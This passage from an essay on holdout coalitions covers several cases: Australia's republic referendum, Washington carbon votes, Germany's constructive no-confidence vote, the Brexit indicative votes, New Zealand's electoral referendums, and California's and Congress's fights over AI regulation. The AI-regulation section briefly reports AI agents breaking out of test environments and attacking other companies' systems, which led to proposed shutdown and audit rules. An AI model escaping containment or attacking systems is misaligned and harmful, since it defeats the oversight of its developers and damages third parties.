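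| First choice | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Queen and governor-general | 24% | 1% | 48% |

The No voters were a *rejecting majority*, one that agrees on voting a proposal down but not on a replacement. This part of the survey had almost equal numbers of Yes and No voters, so it does not match the actual result exactly. But the No vote was clearly split, and Charnock (2001), in *National identity, partisanship and populist protest*, also concludes that supporters of direct election mattered as much to the defeat as monarchists did.

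Monarchists encouraged the split. The official No committee included two prominent republicans who wanted direct election, and the No campaign told voters that "real democrats" should reject a president chosen by politicians. According to the official No case, in the Museum of Australian Democracy's *1999*, the referendum was also about "the type of republic".

Higley and McAllister estimate that 26 per cent of all voters wanted direct election but voted yes, and that 22 per cent wanted it and voted no. If about a quarter of the second group had voted yes, the proposal would have won a national majority, though it also needed majorities in four of the six states to pass.

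The survey asked for first choices, so it cannot show how many of that 22 per cent preferred the Queen to an appointed president. Some may have expected a better offer. Others distrusted politicians enough to think that letting them choose the president would make matters worse. Healy (1999), in *What does 'no' mean?*, gives a left-wing version of a third attitude, that a republic that changed so little was not worth the bother. For a voter who felt that way, *v* was close to 0, so even a small chance of something better justified voting no.

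After the defeat, the Labor leader Kim Beazley promised a plebiscite on whether to become a republic, followed by a vote on a specific model. Labor lost the next election, and neither vote took place. Higley and McAllister had warned that only one defeated proposal had ever passed at a later Australian referendum, so it would have been hard to justify putting the chance of a better offer at 44 per cent. Twenty years later, Brent (2019) was still asking in *The long road to a republic* whether Australia would be the monarchy's last stronghold. Australia has kept the monarchy, as the monarchists wanted, and supporters of direct election have so far gained nothing.

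### Washington State's carbon price

Washington's voters rejected two carbon prices before the state legislature adopted one. The first, Initiative 732 in November 2016, would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton, rising to $25 after a year and slowly after that. It would have returned the money through a lower sales tax, payments to low-income workers and a tax cut for manufacturers. Many businesses opposed it. The state's main labour federation also opposed it, and several environmental and racial justice groups declined to support it. They wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and on the communities that pollution harmed most. The initiative lost by 59 per cent to 41.

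Many of these groups then helped to write Initiative 1631, which went to the voters in 2018. It would have charged $15 a ton, rising by $2 a year plus inflation, and spent most of the money on the causes they had named. Oil companies paid for most of the campaign against it, which cost more than $30 million. Some supporters of Initiative 732 also disliked the new plan, including Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist who urged people to vote no. The initiative lost by 57 per cent to 43.

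In 2021 the legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which caps the state's emissions and makes large polluters buy permits. It spends the revenue much as Initiative 1631 would have. At the first auction, in early 2023, permits sold for $48.50 a ton, compared with the roughly $33 that the tax in Initiative 732 would have reached by then. The price fell to about $26 a year later, when a measure to repeal the law was heading for the ballot. Voters kept the law by 62 per cent to 38.

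These holdouts did get more, but they waited five and a half years. At a discount of 10 per cent a year, the later law must be worth about 1.8 times as much as the rejected one to justify the wait, even if it is certain to arrive. The permit price alone did not meet that threshold. But groups that cared mainly about how the state spent the money may have valued Initiative 732 at very little, and for them the wait was probably worthwhile.

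It is hard to say how much holding out contributed to the 2021 climate law. Democrats won control of the state senate in 2017 and enlarged their majority the next year, which would have made a stronger law easier to pass anyway. If voters had approved Initiative 732, the legislature might have added a cap to it later. Not all the holdouts welcomed the 2021 law. Front and Centered, a coalition of groups representing communities of colour, had declined to support the first initiative and helped write the second. It opposed the law because it did not want companies to be able to trade pollution permits, but the legislature had enough votes to pass it anyway.

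## Voting rules that make critics choose an alternative

MPs who vote against a bill do not have to say what they would accept instead, so Michael Foot and Enoch Powell could stop the House of Lords bill in 1969 without agreeing on what should happen to the Lords. Some voting rules do make critics choose an alternative. Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing another, New Zealanders chose an alternative to their electoral system before deciding whether to adopt it, and British MPs have voted on long lists of options in a single evening.

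### Weimar's rejecting majority

Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, a German chancellor had to resign if the Reichstag, the national parliament, voted no confidence in him, even if the majority did not agree on who should govern next. In December 1926 the Social Democrats brought down Wilhelm Marx's centrist cabinet with the help of the German Nationalists, a right-wing party they would not have governed with. Six weeks later Marx formed a new cabinet that included the Nationalists and was further from the Social Democrats' views than the old one.

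The Nazis and the Communists together won a majority of seats in both Reichstag elections of 1932, with 319 of 608 in July and 296 of 584 in November. By voting together, they could pass a no-confidence motion against any chancellor and cancel any emergency decree. But they were bitter enemies who could never have formed a government together, and no majority government was possible without one of them. In September the Reichstag passed a Communist motion of no confidence in Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 votes to 42. Papen stayed on because President Hindenburg had already signed an order dissolving the Reichstag.

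The no-confidence vote was only partly to blame for the instability of Weimar governments. Most cabinets fell because their member parties quarrelled, and none of the last three chancellors before Hitler left office as the direct result of a no-confidence vote. A stricter rule for such votes might have kept Marx's cabinet in office in 1926, but it could not have given Papen a majority.

### Electing a successor

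In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Carl Schmitt, a constitutional lawyer who later collaborated with the Nazis, argued that if Nationalists and Communists voted against a government for opposite reasons, they were merely obstructing it, and the chancellor need not resign. This test depends on the parties' motives, and a chancellor who wants to keep his job has a strong incentive to decide that they conflict. In 1932 Ernst Fraenkel, a Social Democratic lawyer, suggested a rule that would be much harder to abuse, under which a no-confidence vote would force a resignation only if the Reichstag also proposed a new chancellor to the president by name.

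West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, contains a similar rule, which Maier (2023) describes as a deliberate change from the Weimar constitution. Under Article 67, the Bundestag, the lower house, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. Political scientists call this a *constructive vote of no confidence*. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the election.

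The Bundestag has twice held a constructive vote of no confidence, which removes a chancellor only by electing a successor. In 1972 Willy Brandt lost his majority when several deputies left his coalition, largely over his treaties with Eastern Europe. On 27 April the Christian Democrats nominated their leader, Rainer Barzel, who got 247 of the 249 votes he needed. The ballot was secret, and a Christian Democrat, Julius Steiner, later admitted taking 50,000 marks to withhold his vote. The money appears to have come from East Germany's secret police. In 1982 the Free Democrats left Helmut Schmidt's coalition and agreed to back Helmut Kohl, whom the Bundestag elected by 256 to 235.

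The day after Barzel's defeat, the Bundestag split 247 to 247 on Brandt's budget, which therefore failed. The main objection to Article 67 is that it protects the chancellor's job but does not help him pass bills, so he can remain in office without being able to govern. This happened again after Olaf Scholz's coalition broke up in November 2024. The parties left in his government could not pass a budget, while the opposition, which ranged from the Left to the far-right AfD, had no common candidate.

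Brandt and Scholz both called votes of confidence that they expected to lose, and losing let the president dissolve parliament. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, in its *Judgment of 25 August 2005*, allowed such planned defeats only where the chancellor has really lost the ability to govern with parliament's support. But only the chancellor can call the vote, so a majority that agrees on holding an election but not on a new chancellor cannot force an election, even though letting the voters decide is a reasonable alternative. In Belgium, by contrast, the king can dissolve parliament if a majority votes no confidence without naming a successor.

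Critics also have to agree on much less than it seems, because they must choose a successor but not a programme. In 2018 Spain's Socialists used a constructive vote to replace Mariano Rajoy with Pedro Sánchez, with support from the left-wing party Podemos and from Catalan and Basque nationalists. Eight months later the Catalan parties helped vote down his budget, and he called an election. Israel has had a stricter rule since 2014, under which a majority must approve a complete alternative government, including its ministers and policies.

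Israel was so strict because it had seen that critics can say they have an alternative, and even believe it, and be wrong. In 1990 one of the two main governing parties secretly negotiated a new majority and brought down its own government by 60 votes to 55, but then failed to form another. After nearly three months of bargaining, the other main party ended up in charge.

It isn't clear that the constructive vote makes governments last longer. *Legislative Coalition Breaking* (Hazan, 2015), a working draft, compares five countries that adopted it after authoritarian rule with five that have an ordinary no-confidence vote. In the first group, opponents had tried to remove a government by constructive vote eight times and succeeded four times. In the second, over mostly longer periods, they brought 223 motions, and only four passed. Ordinary votes rarely brought down governments either, and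 Belgium had never lost a government to one before it adopted the constructive vote. But a comparison of ten countries with very different party systems can't settle the question. The rule may also discourage coalition parties from walking out, which a count of motions would miss.

The rule favours whoever is in office, especially a minority government with opponents on both sides. Hazan observes that, in principle, a government with only one or two supporters could survive if its opponents could not agree on a candidate to replace it. The rule also weakens junior coalition partners. A party that leaves the cabinet may lose its influence without bringing the government down, so it may prefer to stay and oppose policies from inside.

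### Twelve alternatives to the Brexit deal

In November 2018 the British prime minister, Theresa May, agreed terms for leaving the European Union. The House of Commons rejected them three times:

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | 202 | 432 |
| 12 March | 242 | 391 |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 |

In the January vote, 118 of May's Conservative MPs rebelled. Most had campaigned to leave the EU, and many objected to the "backstop", an arrangement to keep the Irish border open, because they feared it would tie Britain to EU customs rules indefinitely. The Democratic Unionists, a Northern Irish party that normally kept May in power, opposed the backstop because it treated Northern Ireland differently from the rest of the UK. Labour wanted a permanent customs union, and preferably an election. The Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats wanted another referendum or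 no Brexit at all. Changing the deal to keep closer ties with the EU would have pleased some Labour MPs but made the Conservative rebellion worse.

These critics could not keep things as they were because, according to the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes* (2019), Britain would by law leave without a deal on 29 March if none was agreed. The EU granted a short extension after the second defeat, and MPs took control of the Commons timetable to look for something a majority could support. They proposed sixteen options, and the Speaker chose eight for 27 March, then four from a new list for 1 April. MPs voted yes or no on each option separately, and none of the votes was binding. The results are from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit* (2019) and *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

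| Option | 27 March, for–against | 1 April, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Referendum on whatever deal Parliament approves | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| "Common Market 2.0": the single market plus a customs arrangement | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Labour's plan | 237–307 | not put |
| Cancelling Brexit if needed to avoid leaving with no deal | 184–293 | 191–292 |
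| Leaving with no deal | 160–400 | not put |
| Temporary trade arrangements if there was no deal | 139–422 | not put |
| The single market without a customs union | 65–377 | not put |

May's deal got 286 votes on 29 March, more than any of the alternatives received. It lost by a wider margin than several of them because far more MPs voted on it, including cabinet ministers, who abstained on the alternatives. The customs union proposal would have passed on 1 April if two MPs who opposed it had voted for it.

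MPs were more flexible than the results suggest. Giuliani (2021), in *Twelve Votes for an Exit*, found that almost three-quarters of them supported at least two options and more than 28 per cent supported at least four. But separate yes-or-no votes gave them a reason to withhold support from options they could accept. An MP who wanted a referendum might well prefer a customs union to May's deal, but voting for the customs union would strengthen a rival to the referendum. Kenneth Clarke, the Conservative who proposed the customs union, told supporters of a referendum and Scottish Nationalists who wanted Common Market 2.0 that "we cannot go on with everybody voting against every proposition". He complained that they had nothing against his plan but would not vote for it.

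Clarke had suggested that MPs rank the options instead, using the single transferable vote. That would have made them reveal their second choices, but it might not have helped him. Suppose 35 of 100 MPs most want no deal, 33 most want a referendum, and 32 most want a customs union, which everyone else ranks second. The count eliminates the customs union first because it has the fewest first choices, even though it would beat no deal by 65 to 35 and a referendum by 67 to 33. Comparing every pair of options avoids this problem, unless majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economists Aidt and Sabourian, in *Breaking the Brexit impasse*, thought that a better voting procedure could have found a fair way out even though unanimity was impossible.

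Most of the deal's opponents outside the Conservative Party could agree on seeking more time. On 3 April the Commons passed, by a single vote, a bill requiring May to ask for another extension, and the EU moved the deadline to 31 October. This made the reversion outcome much less frightening. MPs who might have accepted a second choice to avoid leaving without a deal could keep holding out for their first.

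An election ended the deadlock by changing the membership of the Commons. Theresa May announced her resignation in May, and her successor, Boris Johnson, negotiated a looser relationship with the EU. In October the Commons approved his bill in principle by a majority of 30 but rejected his plan to pass it quickly. He won a large majority at an election in December, and Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020.

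The Conservative rebels who wanted a cleaner break therefore did well by rejecting May's deal, but the Democratic Unionists did badly because Johnson's deal separated Northern Ireland from the rest of the UK more than May's would have. Supporters of a customs union or a referendum also did worse than they would have by accepting her deal or, probably, each other's plans. These supporters could not have known this in April, when several of their options seemed within reach.

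### The House of Lords in 2003 and 2007

Before the first of these votes, May warned that similar exercises had "produced contradictory outcomes or no outcome at all". Both had happened in earlier Commons votes on the House of Lords.

On 4 February 2003 MPs rejected all seven options for the mix of elected and appointed members in the House of Lords, as well as abolition. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords Reform* (2003) records that a chamber with 80 per cent of its members elected lost by 284 to 281, so it would have passed if two MPs had changed sides. A fully elected chamber lost by 289 to 272, a fully appointed one by 323 to 245, and abolition by 390 to 172.

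The prime minister, Tony Blair, had supported a fully appointed House of Lords. The existing House was almost entirely appointed, apart from its 92 hereditary peers, so MPs left him close to what he wanted by rejecting every option. According to The Independent's *PM 'committed' to Lords reform after votes fiasco*, he was relieved that MPs could not agree on a formula for electing members. When MPs can reject every option, supporters of the status quo have the advantage, because they can win without showing that a majority supports it.

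MPs then disagreed about what they had decided. The next day Calum Macdonald, a Labour MP, proposed a motion, *Completing House Of Lords Reform* (2003), in which he interpreted the votes as rejecting both full appointment and any direct election. He wanted the government to consider indirect elections. In December, when the government was planning to remove the hereditary peers and leave a fully appointed House, the Liberal Democrat John Barrett responded with another motion, *House Of Lords Reform* (2003). He pointed out that the government was citing a lack of consensus against an elected House while pursuing an option that MPs had rejected by a far larger margin. Barrett was right about the margins, but MPs had still rejected an elected House, if only narrowly.

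In March 2007 MPs voted again and approved two incompatible options, an 80 per cent elected House of Lords by 305 to 267 and a fully elected one by 337 to 224. Some commentators suspected that opponents of election had voted for the fully elected House because they thought the Lords would find it hardest to accept. A week later peers voted by 361 to 121 to stay fully appointed, according to the History News Network's *Peers reject all Lords reform plans*. Neither of the Commons' choices became law.

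### New Zealand's two votes

New Zealand used to elect its parliament by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. In 1986 a royal commission recommended Mixed Member Proportional (MMP), in which parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. In a two-question referendum on 19 September 1992, the government asked voters whether to keep first past the post and which of four other systems they preferred. If a majority wanted change, the leading alternative would face first past the post in another referendum.

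The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums* reports that in 1992, 84.7 per cent voted for change and 70.5 per cent of those answering the second question chose MMP. In November 1993, MMP beat first past the post by 53.9 per cent to 46.1.

Turnout suggests that reformers did not desert in large numbers once they had to choose a particular system, although the vote shares make it look as if more than a third did. Turnout rose from 55 per cent in 1992 to 85.2 per cent in 1993, when the referendum coincided with a general election. Support for change was therefore about 47 per cent of registered voters in 1992 and 46 per cent in 1993, while support for the old system rose from 8 per cent to 39 per cent. The supporters of change may not have been the same people both times, but the 1992 result was clearly a poor guide to how many New Zealanders would defend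 the status quo when it mattered. The Independent's *Kiwis reject 'first past post' voting* reports that the prime minister, Jim Bolger, thought the 1992 vote was partly a protest against politicians.

New Zealand reformers who preferred a system other than MMP had to choose in 1993 between MMP and first past the post. Their favourite had already lost in a first round of voting, so they had less reason to vote against MMP in the hope of a better offer. Australians who wanted a directly elected president in 1999 had no such first round. New Zealand's parliament had also passed the full electoral law in advance, to take effect automatically if MMP won, so voters knew what they would get. According to *The 1993 referendum*, a clause requiring a review after two elections reassured people who worried about making an irreversible mistake.

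This procedure favours reformers who agree that they want change but are divided over the details. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of alternatives, which in this case was Parliament. An alternative needed only more votes than each of the other three, so one with just over a quarter of the vote could in theory have gone forward. The Electoral Referendum Panel's *The Guide to the Electoral Referendum* (1992) told people who wanted no change that they could still vote on the second question, so they could support whichever system they thought would be easiest to beat. MMP's lead was too big for such tactical votes to change the result.

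The order of the questions also matters. When New Zealand considered a new flag in 2015 and 2016, it asked people to choose a design before asking whether they wanted to replace the old one. In the second vote, 56.6 per cent chose to keep the existing flag. If the government had asked about change first, as it had in the 1992 referendum on the electoral system, it might not have needed a competition to find a new design.

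### Why ordinary bills do not work this way

Article 67 makes sense partly because a country always needs a government, whereas it does not always need a new law. If legislators could reject a bill only by passing another, plan A in the earlier example would become law with 40 votes out of 100, because the other 60 could not agree on a replacement.

France comes closer to this than most countries. Under Article 49.3 of its constitution, a government can pass certain bills without a vote unless a majority of all deputies supports a no-confidence motion. Michel Barnier used the article for a social security budget in December 2024. The left and the far right, who had no intention of governing together, removed him with 331 votes out of 577. If France had also required them to elect a successor, Barnier would probably have stayed in office, and his budget would have become law against the wishes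 of most deputies.

A ranked vote that includes the existing law would be much fairer, but legislators have reasons to avoid it. A legislator who wants a strict law does not want to reveal that she would accept a weak one, because the sponsor would then have no reason to offer more. Voters may also punish her for being willing to compromise. Giuliani found that Conservative MPs who had supported several Brexit options tended to do slightly worse at the next election, though the evidence was weak and Labour MPs who compromised did better. Someone also has to choose which options to put to the vote, and a second chamber can reject whatever the first one picks, as the Lords did in 2007.

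These rules are easiest to defend when doing nothing isn't possible, or when nearly everyone thinks it would be worse than several of the options. In 2019 MPs rejected leaving the EU without a deal by 400 to 160, but it could still have happened if they had voted against everything else, so it was fair to ask them for a second choice.

But some critics prefer the status quo, like the residents who wanted their town left as it was. A rule that leaves the status quo off the list makes them choose among changes they do not want. New Zealand avoided this by letting people vote for the existing system, first past the post, in both referendums.

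## Two AI measures stopped by divided coalitions

A governor can veto a bill, and a senator can vote to strike a clause, without choosing a replacement, whereas the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Nine months later the United States Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 1047 would have increased regulation of AI developers, while the moratorium would have stopped states from regulating them, so the two cases show whether divided opposition can stop both kinds of proposal.

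### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Probably no model on the market in 2024 was that large. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* adds that the bill covered versions of other companies' models that someone had spent at least $10 million developing.

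An amended version of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred anyone from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's Attorney General could have sued violators, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

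Wiener made many concessions. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) counts ten major revisions. In August he dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill* describes this as one of the most notable changes. He also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic, which develops Claude, had asked for many of the August changes, and afterwards told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most other large opponents did not change their position.

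The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate by a similar ratio. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years. The opponents could therefore still win by persuading the governor to veto the bill.

### What the opponents wanted instead

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, set out the company's position in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote directly to the governor (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Other opponents published letters, articles and statements, and several were worried about *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them.

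| Opponent | Main objection | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National security is not a matter for a state | Federal rules for frontier models; state laws on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring |
| Meta | Developers would answer for what others did with open-weight models | Uniform national rules, aimed at harmful uses |
| Google | Some duties were unworkable | Amendments; more generally, oversight by each industry's existing regulator |
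| Venture investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Legal risk for start-ups | Penalties for people who misuse AI, or no new law |
| Open-source groups, including Mozilla and EleutherAI | Publishing a model would become too risky | Protection for open-weight models |
| Academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng | Damage to university research and shared models | Li: public investment and better-designed rules; Ng: rules on applications |
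| Members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi | Premature, and might drive companies away | Federal standards first |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Premature, and would duplicate federal work | Federal policy |

These alternatives were largely compatible, since one federal law could have regulated harmful uses, protected open-weight models and funded university research. But Wiener could not offer a federal law, and no amendment could satisfy critics who objected to California acting at all. He could amend the bill to meet the open-source groups' objections, and to some extent he did. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown rule applied only to models that companies "directly control", so a developer would not have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

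Senator Wiener's office replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board. But he didn't say the required tests were unreasonable, and OpenAI had already promised to do similar ones. He also repeated Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere, which would not have helped them, since the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Her other warning, that they might stop releasing models in the state, was more serious, though they would have given up a very large market.

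Kwon's case for leaving the matter to Washington relied on existing federal efforts, such as President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which OpenAI had endorsed, never passed. Wiener had been more pessimistic, saying after the veto, according to Legal Dive, that developers now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, given Congress's "continuing paralysis".

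All of these opponents preferred the status quo to SB 1047, though their first choices differed. An investor who wanted no new law already had his first choice, while OpenAI was left waiting for a federal law that did not pass.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

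Newsom thought the bill covered both too little and too much. These complaints are consistent if he wanted rules based on risk, which would cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens and exempt a large one that sorts customers' emails. But a general-purpose model can do both jobs, and its developer cannot know in advance which one users will give it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if developers can build unsafe systems, rules on their use will be impossible to enforce on either users or the systems themselves.

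Newsom also complained that the bill left out smaller models, which most opponents did not want it to cover. Start-ups and universities feared that the bill would reach them despite its thresholds. They would have fought it much harder if Wiener had answered the governor by removing the thresholds.

The complaint does not by itself justify a veto, because someone who wants rules for every dangerous model should normally prefer rules for the largest ones to none. Newsom also had to argue that the bill would be worse than nothing, which he did by warning of a "false sense of security". Hirschman called this kind of claim a perversity argument. It could be true, for example if legislators lost interest in small models after dealing with large ones. But Newsom gave no evidence for it, and the legislature could have extended the law later.

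He may instead have been holding out for a better bill. On the day of the veto, he announced that leading experts would help the state write new safeguards. He risked much less by waiting than did the liberal senators who rejected Nixon's welfare plan, because his own party controlled the legislature and any new bill would need his signature.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom's experts included Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known academic opponents. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also saw value in independent assessment. They thought the computation used in training was a practical starting point for setting thresholds, preferably combined with other measures.

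Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency instead of giving the state control. The law does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or ban the release of dangerous models.

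SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because it also leaves out smaller models, it seems unlikely that this omission decided the 2024 veto. In Newsom's defence, a law that only requires disclosure is less likely than SB 1047 to convince the public that the state has AI under control. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year.

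Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta and OpenAI commented favourably after Newsom signed it, while Andreessen Horowitz and some trade groups still objected to separate rules for each state. OpenAI's comments are weak evidence that it preferred SB 53 to no law, because it had nothing to gain from criticising a bill that was already signed. If it could accept SB 53, its objection to state regulation in 2024 was less absolute than Kwon's letter suggested, and it probably objected to how much the 2024 bill required.

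### The kill switch returns

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. That September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. A week later, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), he ordered a study of several further measures, including the shutdown requirement he had vetoed.

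The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* sets them out in detail, and in several respects they go further than the bill he had vetoed:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own protocol | Large developers publish their own framework | The state sets a baseline |
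| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Required, by auditors whom the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Not required | Developer must show it can; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Reporting a critical incident | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 48 hours |

The experts also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies, which addresses his earlier complaint about smaller models.

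Another proposal would let the state limit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with little human involvement. The experts did not recommend an immediate limit. In *Newsom*, the campaign AI Special Session argues that this does too little and that a cap on automated AI research should start now. But it does not oppose the plan, since it asks legislators to pass the experts' recommendations as well as the cap.

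By early December 2026, none of the new recommendations had become law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that he wanted it passed before he left office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli told KALW that this was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*, 2026). The old session's bills had all expired on 30 November, and the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, when the new governor would take office.

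That governor will be Xavier Becerra, who called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The opponents of SB 1047 therefore avoided its duties for two years, but may now face a stricter law than the one they defeated.

### A ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One of its clauses would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

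Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that the original Senate text tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. This helped the clause qualify for reconciliation, the budget procedure Republicans were using for the bill. It also gave opponents another objection, because senators worried that their states might lose grants popular with voters.

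Many kinds of people opposed the moratorium:

| Opponent | Main objection | What they wanted instead |
|---|---|---|
| State officials, including 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general | Loss of the states' powers | To keep and extend their own laws |
| Bereaved parents and child-safety groups | Chatbots that harm children | Duties on AI companies, whether state or federal |
| Unions | Loss of protection for workers | State laws on how employers use AI |
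| Populist Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley | A favour to large technology companies | Tighter control of those companies |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee | Harm to children, musicians and conservatives | Federal laws on privacy and children's safety first |
| Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin | States should be free to experiment | No federal standard for now |
| Democrats, including Senator Maria Cantwell | Loss of consumer protection | State laws, with federal ones added |
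| Anthropic | Ten years is too long | A federal transparency standard |

This coalition would have struggled to write a federal law. Blackburn could accept one that overrode the states, provided it protected children and privacy first. Most governors would have resisted such a law, and Johnson did not want a federal standard at all. The Republicans who disliked regulation in general had little in common with the unions.

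Unlike the British MPs who rejected the Brexit deal, the moratorium's opponents did not need a replacement. If the clause failed, states could keep making their own laws, which every group in the table preferred to the moratorium. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI rules.

The status quo also suited the moratorium's opponents because states were already moving toward the regulation they wanted. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. This gave libertarians a reason to want the moratorium, while a governor with her own bill to pass could wait for the moratorium to fail.

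### Why 99 senators voted against it

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who was sponsoring the clause in the Senate. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. The exemptions addressed two of her main objections, as her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law against copying musicians' voices. However, they covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

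Child-safety advocates and others said this condition would let companies challenge the laws the compromise was supposed to save. By Monday evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole clause. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes a statement in which Blackburn explained that states should stay free to act until Congress had passed its own protections. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports a speech in which she listed bills on privacy and digital copies of people that Congress had failed to pass.

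On Sunday Blackburn was willing to accept the shorter moratorium, but on Monday she preferred the status quo. Other opponents had persuaded her that the exemptions were worth less than she had thought. Her view of the status quo had probably not changed.

The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 at about four in the morning on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Far fewer than 99 senators opposed the moratorium itself, since even Cruz voted to remove the clause.

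The amendment needed 51 votes. Assuming all 47 Democrats and allied independents would have voted for it in any case, it needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine were sponsoring it, and Hawley and Johnson had publicly criticised the moratorium, which would have brought the total to exactly 51. If Blackburn had kept her deal with Cruz and no other senator had changed position, the vote would have been tied at 50 and the amendment would have failed. But other Republicans might well have voted for it, particularly those whose governors had complained, so Blackburn's vote may have been less decisive than it appears from this count.

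The separate vote also mattered. Greene had to accept or reject the moratorium along with tax cuts, border money and everything else in the bill, but senators could remove it and keep the rest. A Republican senator could therefore side with his governor without voting against the president's main bill. The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Republican leaders would have lost the bill if one more senator had opposed it over the moratorium, a clause most of them did not care much about.

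### The White House tries without Congress

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in the autumn of 2025, when House Republican leaders sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but they dropped the idea in early December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

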